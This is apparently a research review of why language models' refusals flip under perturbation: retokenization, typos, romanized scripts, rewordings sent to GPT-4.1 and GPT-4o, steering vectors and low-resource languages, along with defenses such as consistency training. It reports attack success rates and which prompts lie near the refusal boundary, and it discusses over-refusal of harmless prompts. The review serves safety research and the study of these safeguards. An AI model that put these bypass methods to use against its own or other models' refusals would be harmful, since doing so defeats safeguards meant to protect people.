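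The model's answers followed the same pattern. It gave no unsafe answers to the normally tokenized prompts. Deep random retokenization, which added dozens of tokens, led to unsafe answers on 22.8 percent of attempts, and searched retokenization did so for 40.0 percent of prompts. These rates are probably too high. A person checked 56 answers that the judge had flagged as unsafe and found 39 cases of harmful compliance, 9 answers about something else, 7 refusals and one degenerate answer. If the same proportions held here, the true rate under random retokenization would be about 16 percent, although the checked answers date from before the researchers corrected an error in how they formatted prompts. Changing the judge can make an even larger difference. For one comparison model, using a second classifier as the judge lowered the measured success rate of the search from 32.5 to 13.0 percent.

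Random retokenization had a large effect on the refusal probe, and the size of the shifts suggests that their direction was not random. Deep random retokenization moved the final activation by roughly two thirds of its length. If that movement were spread evenly over the model's 4,096 dimensions, it would typically shift the activation along the probe's direction by about 1 percent of the activation's length. Shifts of that size could carry 40 percent of the harmful prompts across the probe's boundary only if the prompts' margins were about 0.3 percent of that length, which would be surprisingly small for a probe that had recognized every normally tokenized harmful prompt. More likely, breaking up the words of a harmful request moves the activation towards the harmless side, as one would expect if the refusal signal depends on recognizing those words.

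A probe can also miss a signal that is still present but has changed direction. Wolf and colleagues reject this possibility because a newly fitted probe did no better on the searched prompts. However, they fitted both probes to normally tokenized prompts, so for the original model the two were essentially the same. Only a probe trained on retokenized prompts could show whether the signal had changed direction.

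The results also don't show at which stage the signal disappears. Wolf and colleagues trained what they call a refusal probe to separate harmful prompts that the model had refused from harmless ones. They applied it only at the end of the whole prompt, where activations track refusal more closely than harmfulness. Measuring harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction would show whether retokenization had kept the model from recognizing the harm or only from acting on it.

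The refusal probe's margin on the normally tokenized prompt barely predicted whether the search would succeed, with a score between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Its margin on the searched version predicted the outcome much better, at 0.85. How far the retokenization moved a prompt apparently mattered more than how close the prompt started to the refusal threshold. These figures also predate the correction, and they concern searched splits, so the starting margin might still matter under random noise.

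### Putting the refusal signal back

If retokenization ends refusals by suppressing a signal, restoring the signal should bring them back. Wolf and colleagues tested this on 80 retokenizations, found by search, that had produced unsafe answers. They computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at a middle layer, scaled this vector to its normal strength in harmful prompts, and added it from the last prompt token onward. The model then refused 78.7 percent of the prompts, and unsafe answers fell to 5 percent. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals and left 92.5 percent of the answers unsafe.

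The later layers can therefore still produce a refusal when they receive a strong enough signal. But this does not show that retokenization removed exactly this signal. In the runs before the correction, the same vector led the model to refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts, so much of its effect on the retokenized prompts could come from making the model more likely to refuse any request. The gap between 55 and 78.7 percent may mean that the retokenized prompts still carried some information about harm that the added vector could build on.

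The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a random vector barely moves the activation along the refusal direction. If refusal depends on a threshold along that direction, we would expect the random vector to fail. A better control would be a vector that strongly affects the output in ways unrelated to refusal.

In the same early runs, half the normal strength restored refusal for 15 percent of the prompts, full strength for 76 percent, and double strength for all of them. This pattern is easier to explain if retokenization left prompts at different distances below a threshold than if it left each prompt's refusal signal either intact or gone.

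### Do typos behave like retokenization?

Wolf and colleagues replaced eight characters at random in each of 200 harmful requests. With one altered copy of each request and greedy decoding, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0 to 19.5 percent. That is higher than the results of Vega and colleagues would suggest, where scattered changes usually raised compliance by 7 to 20 points over 25 copies. Wolf and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a public set of mostly one-sentence instructions, so eight characters was probably heavier noise than the 5 percent that Vega and colleagues used. The judge may also have labeled some safe answers as unsafe.

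A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens, so this result alone cannot show which change matters. The training experiments are better evidence.

### Training as a test of the explanations

Wolf and colleagues tried to make the model behave the same way however a prompt is cut into tokens. They kept a frozen copy of the model, the reference, and trained a second copy, the student. The reference received the normally tokenized prompt $t_c$ and wrote an answer $y$. The student received a retokenized version $t_i$ of the same prompt, and training penalized it for predicting different next tokens along that answer:

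$$D(t_c,t_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid t_c,y_{<j})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid t_i,y_{<j})\Big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The method, called consistency training, needs no labels showing which prompts are harmful, because it only trains the model to treat odd tokenizations the way it already treats normal ones.

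The researchers trained one student only on harmless prompts and another on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. To calculate the shift in the table, they measured how far random retokenization moves the final activation for harmful prompts, squared that distance, and divided it by the activation's squared length. The refusal probe is the one fitted to the original model.

| Training | Shift | Refusal probe, searched splits | Unsafe answers, searched splits (%) | Unsafe answers, eight typos (%) |
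|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.454 | 0.317 | 40.0 | 19.5 |
| Harmless prompts only | 0.106 | 0.333 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.014 | 0.921 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Poor reading probably doesn't fully explain why retokenization ends refusals. If it did, learning to read odd tokenizations of harmless prompts should have repaired refusal too, since reading is a general skill. Judging by their activations, the two students handled odd tokenizations of harmless prompts equally well. But the student that had seen only harmless prompts still complied with almost as many harmful ones as before, and with more of those that contained typos.

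A shortcut could also explain this result. Nearly every oddly tokenized prompt in the harmless training set led to a helpful answer, so the student may have learned to answer helpfully whenever it sees broken words. That would explain why typos became more effective after this training. Training on harmful prompts alone had the opposite effect, and the student refused 46.5 percent of harmless instructions. R2D2 seems to have learned a similar shortcut when it began refusing gibberish. Only training on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts forces the student to use the meaning of the request, because the form of the text no longer predicts whether to refuse.

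Wolf and colleagues also conclude that bringing the activations closer to normal is not enough to restore refusal, since the harmless-only training removed about three quarters of the shift. But that figure refers to squared distance. In ordinary distance, the shift fell by only about half, from about 67 to 33 percent of the activation's length. The remaining shift is more than large enough to hide a refusal signal, given that the margin estimated earlier for Llama was about 2 percent. The experiment does show that the part of the shift that matters for refusal can remain when much of the rest is gone.

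The mixed training also partly settled the question about typos. The student never saw a changed character in training, yet typos no longer overturned its refusals. Typos and retokenization had apparently overturned refusals for much the same reason, which supports the suggestion by Vega and colleagues that broken tokens are responsible. This also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models treat odd tokenizations as misspellings.

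The protection also did not extend to optimized strings. When the researchers appended these to the requests, the same type of training raised the rate of unsafe answers from 65.5 to 81.6 percent. A variant that matched the activations at the end of the prompt, instead of the predicted words, lowered the rate to 45.5 percent.

The side effects depended on the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look harmful stayed near 7 percent, and accuracy on three benchmarks fell by 3 to 5 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate of searched retokenization fell from 32.0 to 0.5 percent, but the refusal rate on these harmless prompts rose from 6 to 19 percent.

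### Meanings that a model can recover but does not use

Models sometimes stop refusing a harmful request when it is rewritten, even though they can work out what it means. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 harmful requests in three ways: Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with some letters replaced by digits. These changes are systematic, but like random noise, they break words into unfamiliar tokens and leave the meaning recoverable.

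To test whether a model could identify the meaning of a rewritten request without giving it a chance to refuse, Bin Safi showed it the request with four possible meanings and recorded which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. Qwen3 4B chose correctly for 78.5 percent of the romanized Arabic requests. It refused 5 percent of them, compared with 94 percent in Arabic script. Across models and scripts, the share of requests identified correctly was 22 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the share that the model either answered or refused.

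When the models failed to refuse, they seldom gave harmful answers. Averaged over ten models, 64.2 percent of the responses to romanized Arabic were off topic and 5 percent were on topic. Across all scripts, only 1 percent of the responses contained specific harmful content, and the rate was no more than 5 percent for any combination of model and script. Counting every response without a refusal as compliance would have made mostly off-topic responses look like a serious safety failure.

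The refusal rate rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script when the model was asked to restore the original script first and then answer its own restored version. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on the romanized Hindi requests rose from 34 percent to 86 percent. The better a model restored the text, the more refusals tended to return.

Multiple choice makes recovering a request's meaning look easier than it is, because the correct meaning is among the options and the model only has to match it. Still, a request-by-request comparison shows that recovering the meaning helped but was far from sufficient for refusal. The models refused 18.0 percent of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8.1 percent of the others.

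Bin Safi also copied the final activation from a request in its original script into the model's run on the rewritten version. Copying the activation from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well. The rewritten version apparently lacked a general signal to refuse at that position, one that carries no detail about the particular request. This agrees with the steering results on retokenized prompts, where one vector worked for most prompts.

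Removing the refusal direction gave less uniform results. In three Gemma models, removing the direction found with Arabic script ended 45 to 100 percent of the refusals that remained for romanized Arabic, while removing a random direction ended none. For English with digits, removing the English direction ended 29 percent of the refusals in Gemma 2 9B and almost none in Llama 3.2 3B. Bin Safi takes this as evidence that models that read a rewritten script well refuse requests in it through some other mechanism. The Llama result supports this only weakly, because removing the direction ended only 22 to 30 percent of that model's refusals even in ordinary English.

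### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization, an explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023, fits many of these findings. As Wolf and colleagues describe it, a model's abilities extend to altered inputs that its safety training does not cover. A model learns to read from an enormous range of text, including misspellings and fragments, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of mostly clean requests. There should then be a range of noise levels, between clean and unreadable text, at which the model can still answer a request but no longer refuses it.

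This would explain why text noise tends to end refusals, and why consistency training worked only when it included harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts could help the model read odd tokenizations, but it gave the model no practice at refusing harmful requests tokenized that way. The rewritten scripts seem to fall mostly beyond that range, where the model neither refuses nor understands the request. Mismatched generalization alone would predict many more harmful answers there.

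The contrast between broad pretraining and narrow safety training is too simple, however. Zheng and colleagues found that base models recognize the words in heavily fragmented prompts but respond with near-nonsense. Models learn to answer such prompts fluently during supervised fine-tuning, which also teaches many of them to refuse. The mismatch may therefore arise within fine-tuning, with helpful answering generalizing to odd inputs more readily than refusal does. This could be because helpful examples are usually far more numerous and varied.

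The direct evidence from inside a model is also limited, because Wolf and colleagues ran their probes and steering only on OLMo 2 7B. They measured only behavior on the two other models they trained. OLMo 2 7B tolerated odd tokenizations worst of the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested. In a model that handles fragments more reliably, random retokenization might do less damage to the refusal signal, or it might leave a wider range of noise in which the model processes the request correctly but does not refuse.

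The loss of topic information is a more serious problem for random noise. The topic probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing on randomly retokenized requests. It should have kept most of its accuracy if the model still processed these requests as well as before and had only stopped refusing them. Some flips under random noise may therefore happen because the model no longer detects how harmful a request is, though it still processes enough of the request to attempt an answer. Comparing the topic probe's accuracy on prompts that flipped and prompts that did not, under random splits alone, would help separate flips caused by this loss of understanding from flips where only refusal changed.

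Mismatched generalization is also compatible with a threshold, a level of refusal signal below which the later layers don't produce a refusal. It could explain why noise weakens the signal, but it doesn't predict which requests' signals will fall below the threshold or how far above it each one started.

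## Do many prompts lie close to the point where refusal flips?

Random noise would often end refusals if many refused prompts started close to the point where the model complies. Whether they do depends on what "close" means. A prompt can be close in its text, meaning that changing a few characters ends the refusal. It can be close in activation space, meaning that a short vector would move its activation across the decision boundary. It can be close at the first token, meaning that the model scores a refusal opening only slightly above a compliant one. Or it can have a high flip probability, meaning that a large share of random perturbations end the refusal.

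A prompt can be far from compliance when measured by the model's first-token probabilities but close when measured by edits to its text. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on refusals that opened with a stock sentence, and the model then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. On harmless prompts like this one that look harmful, the training made the model more certain of its first token. But removing a single risky-sounding word changed its first-token probabilities more than it did in a model trained without the stock sentence.

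The first token can also suggest compliance when the model goes on to refuse. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of refusal and compliance words at every token while four open models answered harmful prompts that contained attacks. In 40 percent of the attacks that failed, the scores favored compliance before the first token but favored refusal on average over the answer. In one example from a Mistral model, refusal words began to outscore compliance words at the fifth token.

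### How large are the first-token gaps?

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the gap between the highest-scoring refusal token and the highest-scoring affirmative token for 520 plain harmful requests. The median gap was 1.5 logits in Qwen2.5 0.5B, 12.7 in Llama 3.2 1B and 14.8 in Gemma 2 2B. If each model chose only between those two tokens at temperature 1, the median gap would give the affirmative token a probability of 18 percent in Qwen, about 1 in 330,000 in Llama and about 1 in 2.7 million in Gemma. Under greedy decoding, at least 92 percent of each model's answers began with a refusal token. Since half of Qwen's gaps were below 1.5, roughly 40 percent of the requests must have had a gap between 0 and 1.5 in that model. Many prompts were therefore close to flipping in this very small model, but the typical prompt was far from flipping in the other two.

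These gaps probably overstate the distance, because a model can comply without an affirmative word. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), 31.2 percent of the answers that were not refusals began with "The" and 28.2 percent with "To". Li and Liu keep neutral openings in a separate list, and Weng and colleagues' compliance words include "To" but not "The". A different word list could therefore shrink the gap for the same model.

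The opening of a response also predicts imperfectly whether the model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to measure refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. On a balanced sample, this measure separated refusals from compliant answers with a score of 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing. The phrase covered about 88 percent of refusals, so refusals with other wording cannot explain all of the error.

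### Rewording refused prompts for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o

For larger commercial models, the best evidence concerns flips between neighboring prompts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* made 25 rewordings of each of 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. The rewordings gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, made the request hypothetical or asked for something more general. The study generated them without feedback from the models, though they are not random noise.

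GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94 percent of the reworded prompts. But 31.8 percent of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7 percent of those to GPT-4o had at least one escape, a rewording that the model partly or fully complied with. If escapes had been equally likely for every request, about 74 and 67 percent of requests would have had at least one. Instead, the escapes were concentrated in about 20 requests per model, which averaged about four escapes each.

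How often rewordings ended in an escape depended much more on what the request asked for than on how it was reworded. The table gives the percentages.

| Requested content | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as ransom notes | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Code that records keystrokes | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Other or mixed content | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Executable malware | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contrast with ransom notes is large and appeared in both models, though the zeros do not prove that these refusals can never flip.

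The study summarizes the mixture of outcomes around a prompt as refusal boundary entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of responses with outcome *i* (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A request that the model refuses in all 25 versions has an entropy of 0. With 24 refusals and one full answer, the entropy is 0.96 × 0.059 + 0.04 × 4.64, or about 0.24 bits. An even split among the three outcomes gives the maximum, 1.58 bits.

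Pooling all of a model's responses gives an entropy of 0.346 bits for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o. Like an average flip rate, these figures cannot show how many prompts are near the boundary. The entropy of individual prompts is more informative, and its median was zero in both models, so most requests never flipped. But entropy doesn't measure distance from the boundary, because a prompt also scores zero if every rewording succeeds.

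A model may be right to answer some of the reworded prompts it no longer refuses, because they ask for only a general description, not the finished product. Rewording could therefore make refusals look more fragile than they would under noise that leaves the request unchanged.

### Harmless prompts that models refuse

Closeness to the boundary should also matter for harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* found wrongly refused prompts near the border between harmful and harmless ones, and describes an attempt to find more of them using only the geometry of the activations. The researchers rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked harmful, then kept those whose activations had moved most directly towards a set of harmless prompts that several models refused.

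In English, this selection raised the refusal rate from 6 to 61 percent for Llama 2 7B, and from about 6 percent to 33 percent for the 13B version and 36 percent for the 70B version. But the rate rose only from 1.6 to 2.1 percent for an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 2 7B refused just 1 percent of the Italian prompts. Where the boundary lies depends on the model and the language.

The selection is weaker evidence about distance from the boundary than it appears, because its score measures the direction in which a prompt moved, not how close it ended up to the boundary. The selection also favors prompts that resemble ones already known to cause refusals, which should raise the refusal rate wherever the boundary is.

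Kim and Kim's training experiments show more directly how harmless prompts come to be refused. They trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same 256 harmful requests. One copy learned to give a stock refusal followed by a reason, and another learned to give only the reason. The first answered 39 percent of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in one test set, and the second answered 71 percent. Both complied with only 2 percent of the harmful requests in a standard set, but on a second set the first complied with 2 percent and the second with 6 percent.

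Individual words contributed to the effect. When the stock refusal appeared only in answers to training requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless prompts containing that word. It answered 88 to 90 percent of them when the refusal was attached to a different word or to no word. The test had only 50 prompts per word, so the difference is about eight prompts, but it suggests that a refusal can depend on a learned association with one word, which a typo could easily break.

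However, a single scale does not seem to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, found a separate vector for false refusals. Removing it reduced refusals of harmless prompts while preserving safety on harmful ones. If both kinds of refusal depended only on distance along one direction, weakening that direction enough to stop refusals of harmless prompts should also have stopped refusals of harmful prompts that were similarly close to the flipping point.

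### When harmless steering shrinks the margin

A developer can move prompts towards the boundary without meaning to. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two steering vectors from harmless data. One made models more willing to answer, and the other made them format answers as JSON, a standard layout for structured data. They gave the steered models 400 plain harmful requests. The willingness vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2 to 38.5 percent in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0 to 11.5 percent in Llama 2 7B.

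Xiong and colleagues explain this with a threshold on each prompt's score along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Steering shifts every prompt's score by the same amount. Suppose the model refuses above a score of 2, and three harmful prompts score 2.5, 4 and 7. If steering lowers every score by 1, the model stops refusing the first prompt, and if it lowers them by 3, the model stops refusing the first two. On this account, the result for Llama 3 8B would mean that a little over a third of the requests had margins above the threshold smaller than the shift, and about 60 percent had larger ones. The margins would vary widely, as the spread of flip probabilities also suggests.

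The activations offer some support for this account. In a two-dimensional map of a late layer, steering with the willingness vector moved 60.8 percent of harmful prompts across the line between harmful and harmless ones, and steering with the JSON vector moved 58.2 percent. The map was made with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts distances, so these shares do not measure how close the prompts were to the model's own boundary. The shares are also nearly equal, although the willingness vector caused more harmful answers, so crossing the line in the map is evidently not the same as crossing that boundary.

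The JSON vector may also work more simply, by changing how the answer begins. Steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer. If the answer opens with JSON formatting instead of the usual "I cannot", the model might comply even if its activations still represent the request as harmful.

### Measured margins in other languages

Translating a request changes nearly all of its tokens while keeping its meaning, so it shows how a large change to the prompt affects refusal. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9 percent in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Khmer.

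A harmfulness direction taken from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in those languages, and restoring refusal required adding more of the direction. Translation had apparently moved the harmful prompts closer to the refusal threshold or below it.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on these activations and used it to decide, for each prompt, whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction. The table gives the average distance between a prompt's score and the classifier's threshold, in units that are comparable only within a row.

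| Model | Harmful, refusal restored | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

In every model, the prompts that ended with the wrong outcome were closer to the threshold. This is one of the few measurements of individual prompts' margins, but the threshold belongs to the added classifier, not the model. Any reasonable classifier makes most of its mistakes near its threshold, and the classifier's mistakes account for 93.7 percent of the harmful prompts that Gemma still did not refuse.

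In 67.8 percent of Qwen's remaining failures, by contrast, the classifier had correctly classified the prompt as harmful and the method had added the direction, but Qwen still did not refuse. Closeness in harmfulness cannot explain these cases. Some may not be compliance, because the judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals.

### Noise that turns compliance into refusal

If a prompt lies just beyond the boundary, noise should often bring the refusal back. This does happen with optimized prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, studied a defense that randomly changes characters in a prompt and takes a majority vote over the outcomes. For optimized strings on Llama 2 7B, they fitted the success rate after *k* randomly replaced characters as

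$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

The rate falls from about 30 percent with no changes to about 4 percent with six, so most of these prompts were only a few characters from failing. Prompts that a second model had reworded in ordinary language took more changes to fail.

This closeness probably comes from the search itself. A search that stops soon after it succeeds will tend to end just past the boundary, so its results are weak evidence of how close ordinary accepted prompts are to it. An attack can also fail without the model refusing, because the noise may have made the prompt unintelligible.

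Noise inside a model can also create a refusal. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) gives an example from Huginn 3.5B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The model normally responded to a harmful request with what looked like a copied notice from a forum moderator, but with noise it sometimes gave a proper refusal. Two runs at the same noise strength had different outcomes. This is a single example, and the original response was neither a refusal nor compliance.

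### Three explanations for the flips

If many prompts have small margins, their first-token gaps should be small, and the same prompts should flip under different kinds of noise. Accepted prompts near the boundary should also flip to refusal about as often as equally close refused prompts flip to compliance, unless the noise favors one direction.

Evidence suggests that a minority of prompts lie close to the point where refusal flips. For most requests, the outcome from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o stayed the same under every rewording, and the typical first-token gap was large in two of the three models that Li and Liu tested. Larsen collected 20 answers to each unaltered request and found that the most common label covered fewer than 16 answers for only 6.7 to 12.0 percent of requests, depending on the model. How easily the outcome flips also varies with the subject of the request, under both resampling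 and rewording, as would be expected if some subjects lie nearer the boundary. No one has compared flips in both directions on prompts with matched margins.

The starting margin barely predicted which searched retokenizations would succeed, however, though it might still matter under random noise.

Another possibility is that noise moves prompts a long way, into regions that safety training never covered. If so, even prompts with large margins should flip, the size and kind of displacement should matter more than the starting point, and training on noisy harmful prompts should restore refusal. The results for heavy retokenization fit this explanation, since it moved activations a long way and lost its effect after training on both harmful and harmless prompts. The results for languages with little training text also fit.

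The idea that noise moves a prompt far from what safety training covered is a poor explanation for light noise, since a single typo usually moves the final activation only slightly. It also doesn't fit the rewordings for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were in ordinary English of a kind that safety training had presumably covered. If light noise ends a refusal with only a small move, the margin must be small in the direction the noise tends to move the activation, as the estimated 2 percent margin for Llama 3.1 8B might be.

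The boundary could also be so irregular that distance along one direction is a poor predictor of whether a prompt will flip. If so, similar versions of a prompt should have very different outcomes, and noise that flips one prompt should often fail on another. Ordinary paraphrases did change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and vectors that ended one refusal were not much better than average at ending others. The separate vector for false refusals is further evidence that one direction does not fully account for refusal.

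But a smooth boundary that depends on several directions could produce the same results. A prompt may look far from the boundary along the direction researchers measure but be close to it along another. An erratic boundary would also make it hard to explain why models from different companies agree so well on which prompts are easiest to flip, or why requests for ransom notes flip easily and requests for malware code do not. The evidence is therefore good for several directions but weak for an irregular boundary. Measuring the first-token gap for many noisy copies of each prompt would help show whether the boundary is smooth or irregular. Similar edits should change the gap by similar amounts if it is smooth, and cause large, unrelated jumps if it is irregular.

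### Which prompts are close?

The small-margin claim fits requests whose status is unclear. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered only 40 to 60 percent of the answers for 7.9 percent of requests, and most of these requests concerned copyrighted material. But a label can be unstable without refusal being close to flipping. One copyright request drew two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones, so the answers differed mainly in how much they provided.

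Harmless prompts that contain risky words also lie close to the point where refusal flips. So do requests for ransom notes and other harmful text that resembles ordinary writing, and a large share of plain harmful requests to very small models such as Qwen2.5 0.5B. Steering can also move prompts close to this point when light noise would not otherwise have flipped them.

The idea that prompts lie close to the point where refusal flips does not fit most plainly harmful requests to larger models. Responses to the requests for executable malware never flipped in GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, and responses to Larsen's self-harm requests were also stable. When a refusal of this kind fails under heavy retokenization or in a language with little training text, it is more likely that the change moved the prompt a long way than that the prompt started near the boundary.
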